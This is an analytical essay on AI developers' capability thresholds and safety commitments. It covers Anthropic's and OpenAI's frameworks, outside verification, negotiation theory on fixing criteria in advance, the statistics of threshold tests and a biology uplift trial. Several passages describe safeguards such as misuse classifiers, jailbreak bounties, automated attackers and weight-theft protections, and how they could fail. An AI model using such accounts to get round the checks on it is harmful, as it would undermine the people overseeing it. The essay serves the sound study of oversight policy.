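# Capability thresholds and outside verification of AI developers' safety commitments

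## What is a capability threshold, and what does it commit a developer to?

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an AI system requires specified safeguards or decisions. Developers of the most advanced models set these thresholds in safety frameworks, their published policies on severe risks. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The thresholds mostly concern help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

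A capability threshold obliges a developer to act only if a promise is tied to it. Holden Karnofsky, in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, called this promise an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay deployment or development if it needs time to build them. Karnofsky, who had helped to work out the idea the year before, saw it as a possible compromise between people who expect dangerous capabilities within a year and people who doubt they will ever arrive. Both can accept the promise, because if the skeptics are right, the developer will have to do little beyond some testing.

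### Where the commitments came from

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first company policy on September 19 of that year. Anthropic (2023) limited the policy to catastrophic risks. It defined these as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own frameworks by mid-2024. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which called for them to publish such policies by the next summit, in France in 2025. Four more companies joined later.

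The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. At least eight of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments had therefore published none. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks (Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's have none), and Cohere's deals with harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs rather than catastrophes. Legislators have still borrowed from such frameworks, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces parts of Californian, New York and European AI law to them.

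### The parts of a commitment, and one example

An if-then commitment has five parts: a feared harm, the capability that would enable it, a test for that capability, the safeguard that the capability calls for, and a rule for what happens if the safeguard is missing. The threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, 2026, is a useful example because Anthropic already treats its current models as having crossed it. Non-novel weapons are ones that people already know how to make. Anthropic has a separate threshold for new ones.

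The harm is a catastrophic attack by people who could not have carried it out on their own. The threshold rests on a hypothesis about what stops such people. Karnofsky's version is that expert advice is scarce, and that a model that could replace an expert would greatly increase the number of people able to build and use these weapons. If the real obstacle is something else, such as materials or laboratory skill, then a model that gives excellent advice adds less danger than the hypothesis implies.

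The capability needs the most careful wording. Anthropic's threshold covers AI systems that can "significantly help" individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them, where the weapons have serious potential for catastrophic damage. This specifies who gets the help and what they do with it, but not how much help is significant or what it is compared with. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry does name a baseline: the model must give a novice meaningful assistance beyond what unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would provide. The baseline matters because if a developer compares each new model with last year's, every improvement looks small and no model ever crosses the threshold, however much capabilities have grown in total.

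To design the test, Karnofsky starts from an experiment that nobody could run. It would give determined people with moderate funds and no relevant expertise a weapon to make, some basic equipment and the AI model, then measure whether they succeed more often than a control group without the model. Researchers can approximate this by having volunteers carry out similar laboratory work with a harmless stand-in, or by having a human expert play the part of a future model to learn where advice helps most. When Karnofsky wrote, the most common method was to ask the model chemistry and biology questions. These are deliberately easier than the real task, so a poor score is decent evidence that the model is not yet dangerous, but a high score is only weak evidence that it is.

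Anthropic does not commit to any particular test in version 3.4 because, it says, it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide the matter. Its system cards, the reports that accompany its models, describe the testing it does. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed probing by experts, two "uplift trials" (which measure how much better people do with the model's help) and a set of automated evaluations. In practice, the threshold takes effect once tests can no longer rule out that a model has reached it, so no positive finding is required. In its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that it could not rule out that the model gave the relevant help, and it applied the stronger safeguards on that basis. It has since continued this approach, treating Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, its shorthand for this threshold.

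The safeguards attached to the threshold are Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. One of their two parts guards against misuse by customers. Separate AI models called classifiers screen users' requests and the main model's answers, though vetted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also uses its own attacks, paid bounties and threat intelligence to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of talking a model out of its restrictions. Anthropic (2026) still includes the company's October 2024 plans for this system, which describe four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers that update their score while the answer is being generated, slower monitoring afterward, and a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks.

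The other half protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who steals the weights can train the refusals away and run the model without a classifier. The 2024 plans therefore included requiring more than one person to authorize access to the weights, and planting fake weights as bait for intruders. In version 3.4, Anthropic reserves the right to change the specifics but promises that its measures will stay at least as robust.

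That leaves the rule for a missing safeguard. Karnofsky's model commitment has a strict one: a developer that cannot put the mitigations in place should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. Anthropic used to have something close to this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.4 contains no stop rule for known chemical and biological weapons. Its only binding provisions on delay sit in an appendix, they depend on what competitors are doing, and they apply only to models that cross the automated-research threshold, Anthropic's line for AI that can replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. (Anthropic withdrew the earlier, unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, citing its rivals.)

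Suppose someone published a jailbreak tomorrow that made the classifiers useless. Anthropic would be breaking its promise to keep its protections as robust as before. It would have to report a noteworthy lapse, generally in its next risk report, and explain there why the benefits of its models still justified the risks. Anthropic publishes these written assessments of overall risk every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether the explanation was good enough. The policy would not require the company to take the model off the market, although Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its rules do not cover.

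Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows these policies closely, concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewritten framework is a plan of action and contains no real commitments. That seems too strong for the biological threshold, where Anthropic promises to maintain named protections and could visibly break that promise. But he is right that Anthropic can rewrite the document whenever it likes. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, makes the same point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and adds that it was also true of the earlier versions, including the ones that sounded binding.

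### Thresholds of computing power and of risk

Developers and governments also use thresholds that measure something other than ability. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) describes levels that correspond roughly to "model size or capabilities", as if they were interchangeable, but the two behave quite differently.

A compute threshold is a quantity of computation used in training. A developer knows that quantity before it runs any tests, which makes the threshold easy to apply and hard to dispute. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold or six months' worth of later improvements had accumulated. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, so three times the computation combined with three times the algorithmic efficiency is a ninefold increase. Compute is only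 a proxy for capability, so passing such a threshold means that the developer should test the model again, but doesn't show whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

A risk threshold is a ceiling on expected harm, which depends on more than a model's capability. In an invented example, 100 people a year would attempt an attack, and a model's advice would raise each one's chance of success from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. Without safeguards, the model adds 0.9 successful attacks a year. If safeguards deny the advice to 95 of the 100, it adds 0.045, or about one every 22 years. The safeguards cut the added risk by a factor of twenty without changing the model's capability. Anthropic makes the same kind of argument for selling models that it treats as past the biological threshold.

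Nobody can estimate such numbers with much confidence, which is a good reason to base thresholds on capability. The distinction between capability and risk thresholds is not always clear, though. Google DeepMind words its threshold for weapons of mass destruction in terms of additional expected harm. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as METR quotes it, asks companies to define their tiers by capability but lets them add estimates of risk.

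### Release, training and internal use

A commitment also has to specify which activity stops. OpenAI's framework, which is typical, requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model at the "High" level, along with security controls during development. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Six had both. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA had them only for development, and Cohere had neither. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which predates the company's 2026 rewrite, so Anthropic's place among the six is out of date.

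Which activity matters depends on the harm. Bad advice to customers begins with release, so a condition on release addresses most of it. The weights can be stolen as soon as they exist. A model that speeds up AI research does so inside the company, perhaps months before release, and a condition on release would not restrict that use. A developer can restrict each activity separately. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30, 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, had postponed early training of its next model from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using any newly trained model for research on future ones.

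### What an outsider could check

So far, outsiders have to take the developer's word for nearly everything. They might want to verify that the capability is as the developer claims, that the safeguards exist and work, or that the developer made the decision it promised. Each of these needs different evidence, and a developer can pass one check and fail another.

Checking capability matters most when a developer says that a model falls short of a threshold, because the developer benefits from that answer. When Anthropic concedes that a model has reached the biological threshold, outsiders have little to dispute. But Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 falls short of the threshold for novel weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined that judgement using only public evidence. It highlighted how much the judgement depends on evaluations that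 take a lot of human labor, which an outsider would struggle to repeat.

Outside reviewers can give a more precise answer when they have better access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive unpublished data, both supplied by the company. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the "early warning threshold" for automated research. Readers can't check the private evidence themselves, so they have to trust METR. In remarks carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had heavily redacted METR's work on the speed of Anthropic's research, which made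 that work harder to check. He argued for closer access through embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer much as employees do.

Some capability claims are forecasts about future models, so a reviewer has to judge the forecast without a finished model to test. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 securities filing in which Anthropic declared its automated-research threshold met because of what it expects from future models.

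Verifying a safeguard means checking both that it exists and that it works. An outsider can attack the classifiers from an ordinary account, and Karnofsky proposed that a developer should count its protections as sufficient only if a dedicated team of attackers, perhaps from outside the company, fails to get through. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated attacker and compared it with the bounty hunters who had attacked its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Anthropic considers that it met its goal of matching or beating everything those participants had found together. This is encouraging evidence that Anthropic can find holes, but the company graded itself, and the result does not show how many holes remain. The security of the weights is even harder to judge from outside. Customers cannot see whether a second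 person really has to approve access to them, so a reviewer would need to inspect the company's systems.

Checking whether a developer made the decision it promised depends on the developer's records. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed its lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests had left out basic elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and they do look minor, but an outsider could hardly have found them without the company's internal dates and test logs.

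Version 3.4 has a third party review such records about once a year. The review covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether the outcomes were sound. Anthropic guarantees a fuller external review only when a heavily redacted risk report covers models past the automated-research threshold, or when its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one. On biological weapons, the yearly reviewer could establish that the risk reports came out on time and that the right people approved them, but would have no rule for judging a decision to keep selling a model while its classifiers were failing.

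## Why settle the criteria before the decision has to be made?

Once the evidence is in, everyone concerned knows which answer each possible rule would give, and most of them want a particular answer. This is a problem for a developer that leaves such decisions open and relies on its chief executive to listen to everyone and use good judgement at the time. Negotiation theory explains what tends to go wrong in that position, and economists have tested part of the explanation in experiments.

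### Principled negotiation

In *Getting to Yes* (1981), Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, and William Ury, an anthropologist, proposed a method called principled negotiation. Negotiators using it keep personal quarrels apart from the problem, discuss interests instead of positions, and look for options that leave both sides better off. These steps can increase what both sides gain from a deal, but some interests still conflict, as when a tenant wants a lower rent and the landlord wants a higher one. Fisher and Ury advise negotiators to resolve such conflicts by insisting on objective criteria, meaning standards or procedures that do not depend on what either side wants.

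The alternative is a contest of will, in which each side names a figure and waits for the other to give way. Fisher and Ury reject these contests because they are slow, sour the relationship and reward whoever is more stubborn, so the result has little to do with the merits. One of their examples concerns the safety of a house. The owner has a fixed-price contract that calls for concrete foundations but doesn't specify their depth. The contractor proposes two feet, and the owner thinks five is more usual. The contractor then says that he gave way over the roof girders, so it is the owner's turn. A sensible owner would reject that argument and ask what the building code requires and how deep the neighbors' foundations are, because neither answer depends on how much the contractor wants to save on concrete.

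The main test of an objective criterion is whether it is independent of both sides' wishes. Fisher and Ury add that it should be legitimate and practical, and that each side should be willing to have it applied to itself. A property company that insists on its standard contract when it sells should accept the same contract when it buys. Market value, precedent, professional standards and even tradition all qualify as objective in this sense, and two objective criteria can lead to different answers to the same question.

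Fisher and Ury distinguish fair standards from fair procedures. A standard, such as setting rent at what similar apartments cost, supplies the answer once the facts are known. A procedure only specifies how to reach an answer, and people can accept it without agreeing on any standard. For example, two children can divide a cake by having one cut and the other choose. Drawing lots and letting a third person decide are also procedures.

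Fisher and Ury recommend agreeing on principles before discussing figures, but they don't require negotiators to settle the criteria before a dispute begins. The homeowner and the contractor in their example look for criteria during the dispute. One of their procedures, however, depends on timing. Before divorcing parents decide who will get custody, they can agree on the other parent's visiting rights. Either parent might end up as the visitor, so both have a reason to make the terms fair.

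### Judging the evidence before taking a side

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, tested what happens when people study a dispute before they know which side they are on. Their subjects negotiated in pairs over a real case from Texas in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. Both members of a pair read the same 27 pages of testimony and knew that the other had read them. A judge had also read the testimony and decided on an award, which the subjects did not know.

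*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the rules. The defendant started with $10, and every $10,000 of settlement moved $1 of it to the plaintiff. The pair had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes both submitted a bid, and if the bids overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. If not, each side paid $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If they never settled, the defendant owed the judge's award of $30,560, and each side's fees came to $25,000. That was $2.50 each in real money, so the two sides together lost half of the $10 they were dividing.

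Before bargaining, the subjects privately guessed the judge's award, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and wrote down what a neutral third party would consider fair. The researchers varied only the order of events. Some subjects learned their role before reading the case and making these two judgements, while others learned it afterward, just before the negotiation. Of the pairs who knew their roles from the start, 28 percent failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of those who learned them later.

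In earlier experiments, the same researchers had found that pairs with more biased expectations settled less often, but that may have been because stubborn people are both more biased and worse at settling. Random assignment to one order or the other rules out that explanation. According to Autor, the researchers hypothesized that people find it easier to read information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

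The size of the effect is less certain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Subjects who learned their roles early again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and the Bayesian analysis shifted most of the credibility to a model with no effect. They still call the replication a success, partly because subjects' tendency to weigh the legal arguments in their own favor fully accounted for the effect of knowing their role. It seems reasonable to trust the direction of the 1995 result but put little weight on the size of the gap between 28 and 6 percent.

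A role can also keep affecting people after they give it up. In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2014) had participants act as prosecutor or defense counsel and then predict the court's ruling. The predictions leaned toward their old side even though the role was over and they expected a substantial payment for accuracy. Real lawyers' predictions lean the same way, but as Spamann (2024) points out, citing earlier work, lawyers partly choose which side to work for. Inside an AI company, too, people who already worry about catastrophes are more likely to join a safety team. The experiments suggest that the job would then push their reading of the evidence further in that direction, and that working on the release team would push people the other way.

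The 1995 experiment supports fixing criteria early less than it first appears to, because nobody in it fixed a criterion. Both groups had the same one, the judge's award, and knew about it before they negotiated. The subjects who settled more often had formed their view of the evidence before they had a side. Release and safety teams cannot copy that, since they have had their sides for years. A year before a launch, they know their side but not what the model will score, or whether a particular way of counting will help or hurt them. Even then, the release team can guess that a lower threshold will cause it trouble sooner. The subjects were also inexperienced and playing for a few dollars, as Autor notes.

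The evidence for making the criteria precise is better. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), people bargained under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money. Each side's idea of a fair outcome favored itself, and strikes lasted longer when this bias was bigger. In a second experiment, extra background information about the dispute made the bias worse because it gave people more to be selective about.

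Developers cannot rely on training their staff instead, because bias is not easy to correct. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) used the motorcycle case again and asked half of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Only 4 percent of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of the others. But in the researchers' earlier work, only telling people about the bias had no effect. Those people expected their opponents to be biased and thought that they themselves were immune.

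Later results are more mixed. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) gave a similar exercise to some of their 468 law students. It reduced the bias in the students' predictions of what a court would award, but not in their views of what settlement would be fair. They also cite a study in which the exercise did not work at all for practicing lawyers with real cases. If the difference between predictions and fairness judgements also holds for AI developers, a rule based on whether a model solved half of a set of tasks leaves less room for bias than one based on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

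### Precommitment

Temptation is another reason, besides bias, to decide early. A chief executive may read the evidence correctly, see that the rule calls for a delay, and launch anyway because the launch is worth a great deal. A person who expects to be tempted can restrict their later choices now, which is called precommitment.

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how restricting your own choices can help you, and what makes such a restriction hold. In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Saying "I won't go higher" achieves little, because the seller knows that the buyer would rather pay $17,000 than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now leave him worse off than not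 buying, and the seller can see this. The bet works because the forfeit is larger than anything he could gain by giving in, and because he can't cancel it alone.

Schelling later wrote about people who bargain with their own future selves. He described a Denver clinic where patients addicted to cocaine could leave the staff a letter that would ruin them if mailed. A doctor, for instance, might confess to the state medical board and ask it to revoke his license. The patient then took laboratory tests at random times, and if a test found cocaine, the clinic mailed the letter. Like an if-then commitment, this arrangement has a test and a consequence that both sides know in advance, but the patient neither runs the test nor holds the letter.

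In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the political theorist Jon Elster argues that to bind themselves, people must set something in motion in the outside world that makes it harder to give in later, and doing so must be easier than resisting later would be. Merely deciding to resist is not enough. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering toward them, so he had his crew, who could not hear the song, tie him to the mast, and he told them to ignore his later orders.

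A restriction is hard to undo when someone else controls it, when undoing it brings a heavy penalty, or when undoing it takes longer than the temptation lasts. A safety framework is a weak restriction by these standards because the developer can rewrite it at will. Publishing the framework makes it somewhat harder to change, since employees, customers and journalists can notice a change and object, but publication did not stop Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause. A developer that wanted a stronger restriction could give an outside body a veto over amendments, or let them take effect only after several months' notice.

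Elster later became more cautious about extending this idea from individuals to groups. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he argued that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, not themselves. It is reasonable to suspect the same of a company. When a safety team gets a threshold into the framework, it is mostly restricting the release team, which may never have seen a need for the restriction.

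### A disagreement in launch week

The theory is easier to judge in a particular case. The example here is a new application of Fisher and Ury's ideas, since they did not write about AI developers, and its numbers are invented.

A week before launching a new model, a developer tests it on 100 biology tasks. The model solves 48. Eight of the other 52 never ran properly because the testing software crashed. The release team wants to launch on schedule, but the safety team wants six weeks to build stronger safeguards.

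Suppose first that nobody has agreed on a criterion. The release team says that the company's previous model solved 44 of the tasks and has caused no known harm, and that a rival already sells a model that does about as well. The safety team replies that human experts average 45, and that the model before the previous one solved only 20. These are all objective criteria in Fisher and Ury's sense, since none of them depends on what anyone wants. But each team saw the score before choosing the criteria that help its case. The release team also has an advantage if the launch goes ahead unless somebody stops it, because it can win by keeping the argument going for a week. If the chief executive steps in, he will have a good estimate of what six weeks of delay would cost but a poor estimate of the danger.

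Now suppose that the two teams agreed a year ago that a score of 50 percent calls for the stronger safeguards. The previous model, the rival and the human experts no longer matter. The eight crashed tasks do. If they count as failures, the score is 48 out of 100, and the launch goes ahead. If the developer leaves them out, the score is 48 out of 92, which is 52 percent, and it does not. Both methods are defensible, and everyone knows which one favors whom. (A score this close to the line would be doubtful even without the crash, because of measurement error.)

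The agreed number has still helped a great deal. The teams began by arguing over how dangerous is too dangerous, and now they disagree only about eight tasks. A careful developer would also have a rule for crashes, which would have prevented even this disagreement. But next time the rules will have a different gap, perhaps in how many attempts the model gets at each task.

In a third version, the teams also agreed a year ago that a named outside evaluator would settle any scoring dispute within three days. The evaluator reruns the eight tasks, and the model needs to solve two of them to reach the threshold. It solves three, for a score of 51, so the launch has to wait.

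Fisher and Ury would call the number a standard and the evaluator a procedure, and the procedure is useful when the standard doesn't settle the question. Having an evaluator also changes how the two teams argue. The release team gains nothing by holding out for a week, because the ruling will arrive on the third day regardless. It has to find reasons that would persuade someone who loses nothing if the launch slips. Both teams will probably be too confident about the ruling, as the subjects in the motorcycle case were about the judge, but that cannot delay the decision.

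The outside evaluator decides how to score the test but has no say in whether 50 percent was a sensible threshold or whether the tasks measure anything dangerous. If the chief executive can overrule the evaluator, the ruling is only advice. But to approve the launch against that advice, he would have to overrule a written finding by a named outsider, which he didn't have to do in the first version.

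### Bargaining over the criteria, and renegotiating them

James White, a law professor at the University of Michigan, reviewed *Getting to Yes* in the *Journal of Legal Education* in 1984 and found it naive about disputes in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Several respectable criteria usually apply to such disputes, and each side will argue for whichever one favors it. The parties then end up bargaining over criteria instead of positions, and a criterion may be little more than a justification for what one side already wanted.

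Negotiations over teachers' pay in Pennsylvania support his view. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of unions and school boards there. Pay in comparable districts is the kind of criterion that Fisher and Ury recommend, but each side chose comparison districts that favored its own position. Strikes were more common where the two sides' lists differed more. The study was a survey, not an experiment, and some of the answers may have been tactical. People also interpret broader principles in their own favor. *Behind the veil of ignorance* (Kriss, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2011) surveyed college students in the United States and China about the costs of limiting climate change, and found that each group's idea of a fair division favored its own country.

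In a reply published alongside White's review, Fisher accepted that standards conflict and rarely single out one answer. He argued that people still do better by debating which standard fits the case than by finding out who will give in first. A party can change its mind in response to a reason without looking weak, and the debate usually narrows the range of outcomes. *Getting to Yes* gives an example from the Law of the Sea negotiations. India wanted mining companies to pay $60 million in advance for each deep-seabed site, and the United States wanted no advance fee. Both came to trust an economic model built at MIT, which indicated that a fee of that size would make mining nearly impossible but that companies could afford a smaller one. Both governments then shifted their positions.

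White seems right about how people behave, and Fisher about which kind of argument is better to have. Timing affects how much White's point matters. In launch week, arguing over the criterion means arguing over the launch. A year earlier, the two teams will still bargain, and the more powerful one may get most of what it wants, but neither knows exactly what to ask for. The release team, for example, has no reason yet to care how the developer counts crashed tasks.

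Early agreement has a different weakness, which economists study in work on incomplete contracts. Oliver Hart and John Moore, in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), started from the fact that no contract can provide for every future circumstance. When something unforeseen happens, the parties will renegotiate if both can gain by it. A promise never to renegotiate is hard to believe because both would then want to break it.

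Suppose the delay in the launch-week case would cost the developer $40 million. The safety team offers to drop its objection if the model refuses most advanced biology questions for the first six weeks, which would cost $5 million. Both teams prefer this to the rule they agreed on. It might be the better decision, since whoever set the threshold a year ago knew less than both teams know now. But the people who would suffer in an attack have no part in the bargain, so the teams' agreement is weak evidence that the deal is safe. A rival's launch in the same week would add to the pressure to drop the rule.

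A safety framework is easier to change than a contract because the developer doesn't need another party's consent. Requiring an outside evaluator's consent would prevent the developer from changing the framework alone. The developer could also settle in advance how it will revise its criteria, for example by applying a new threshold only to models it has not yet tested. It could then correct a badly chosen threshold for the next model, but a model that had already crossed the old threshold would still be held to it.

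## Can a capability threshold be measured objectively?

In the launch-week example, a score of 51 out of 100 stopped the launch, and a score of 48 would have let it go ahead. But a model that can solve half of all such tasks could easily score anywhere from 40 to 60 on a sample of 100, depending on which tasks it gets. The two teams had agreed on an objective criterion, but it still left the launch largely to chance. Even a perfectly precise score would only show how well the model does on those tasks, and the developer would still have to infer whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

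### From a danger to a verdict

A developer first chooses tasks to represent the danger. For biological weapons, these have mostly been written questions and short exercises. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that such benchmarks leave out the hands-on skill that laboratory work requires. The benchmarks also don't show whether a beginner would know what to ask the model. The problem extends beyond biology. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, says it is very difficult to make sure that results mean much outside the test's specific settings.

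The developer then has to bring out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. A poor prompt or a missing tool can hide something that a determined user would find later, so a low score may only reflect a weak attempt, and there is no obvious point at which to stop trying. Anthropic once had a fixed rule of using 1 percent of compute for elicitation, but in October 2024 it replaced this with a requirement to match the effort it expected from potential adversaries, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). That is a better target, but it depends on a guess about the adversaries, who may have months to work on a model, while testers often have days. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted,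 at least 20 are often necessary.

Scoring a model requires someone to decide what counts as success. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks that it can complete at a given success rate. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model's horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. The model would therefore cross a one-hour threshold if the required success rate were 50 percent, but not if it were 80 percent. The right rate depends on the harm. An attacker who can try again after each failure may only need a model that works half the time, while a company that wants to replace its researchers needs a more reliable one.

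Part of the error in a score is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of tasks grows. METR put the upper limit for the same 50 percent horizon at more than 20 hours and attributed this to noise from limited test data. The rest of the error comes from unsuitable tasks or weak elicitation, and adding more tasks of the same kind does not reduce it.

The developer can reach a verdict only after that. It may conclude that the model is below the threshold, that the model has reached it, or that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Many disputes about thresholds are really about what to do in the third case.

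### The burden of proof

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer sets its threshold at completing 60 percent of a set of 200 tasks. It also sets an early-warning threshold at 45 percent, meant to leave time to prepare.

A new model solves 100 of the 200 tasks, or 50 percent. The standard error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 200, or about 3.5 percentage points, and a 95 percent interval extends about twice that far in each direction. The model's success rate on tasks like these is therefore probably between 43 and 57 percent. The best estimate is past the early warning, but the whole interval is below the 60 percent threshold, so the developer could reasonably conclude that the model has not reached it.

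Now suppose the developer's earlier models each gained about 8 points in the months after testing, as users found better prompts and tools. Adding 8 points to allow for weak elicitation raises the estimate to 58 percent and shifts the interval to 51 to 65 percent, which includes the threshold.

The same test results can lead to different decisions, depending on who has to prove what. Proving that the model is dangerous requires the whole interval to be above 60, and proving that it is safe requires the whole interval to be below 60. The interval meets neither condition. If the safety team has to prove danger, the launch therefore goes ahead without stronger safeguards. If the release team has to prove safety, the launch waits. A rule that follows the best estimate would allow the launch, because the estimate is two points below 60.

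A bigger test would help only up to a point. The developer would need about 2,400 tasks, twelve times as many as it has, to bring the top of the interval down to 60. Cutting the allowance for elicitation from 8 points to 3 would achieve the same with the original 200 tasks. An allowance of 15 would put even the best estimate over the threshold. Each team will know which allowance it prefers, and the allowance affects the result this much even though it has the least evidence behind it.

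Whichever team has the burden of proof, there will be mistakes. If the release team has to prove safety, a model whose full ability, with good elicitation, is 55 percent will fail to get clearance about seven times in ten, even though it is safe by the developer's own definition. If the safety team has to prove danger, a model whose full ability is 65 percent will be cleared about as often. When the potential harm is catastrophic, delaying a safe model by a few weeks seems a much smaller mistake than releasing a dangerous one, which is a good reason to put the burden on the developer.

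Developers can use the same reasoning to set the early-warning threshold. Subtracting 8 points for elicitation and 7 for sampling error from 60 leaves 45, the highest score at which this developer can still rule out that its model has reached the capability threshold. If its scores tend to jump by 10 points from one model to the next, and new safeguards take as long to build as the time between models, the early-warning threshold should be lower still.

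For biological weapons, Anthropic already places the burden of proof on itself. But a threshold that takes effect when there is doubt does not establish how dangerous the model is. Someone has to measure the danger more directly to find that out.

### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the largest such measurement so far, a harmless version of the experiment that Karnofsky had described. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructor or written protocols. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. The other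 76 had only the internet.

The researchers' main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with the models cutting a beginner's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

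The interval is so wide because very few participants succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without the models and 40.4 percent with them. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 400 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

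The researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They did not plan this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the registered one. Other results also suggest a benefit, though. People with the models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and 69 percent of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of the others. Overall, a modest benefit seems most likely.

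Anthropic's wording for known weapons, "significantly help", doesn't give a number for deciding whether a modest benefit crosses the threshold. If the threshold were a doubling of a beginner's chances, the later estimate would still not settle the question, because 2 lies well inside the interval. Neither a developer that has to prove safety nor a critic who has to prove danger could do so with this trial.

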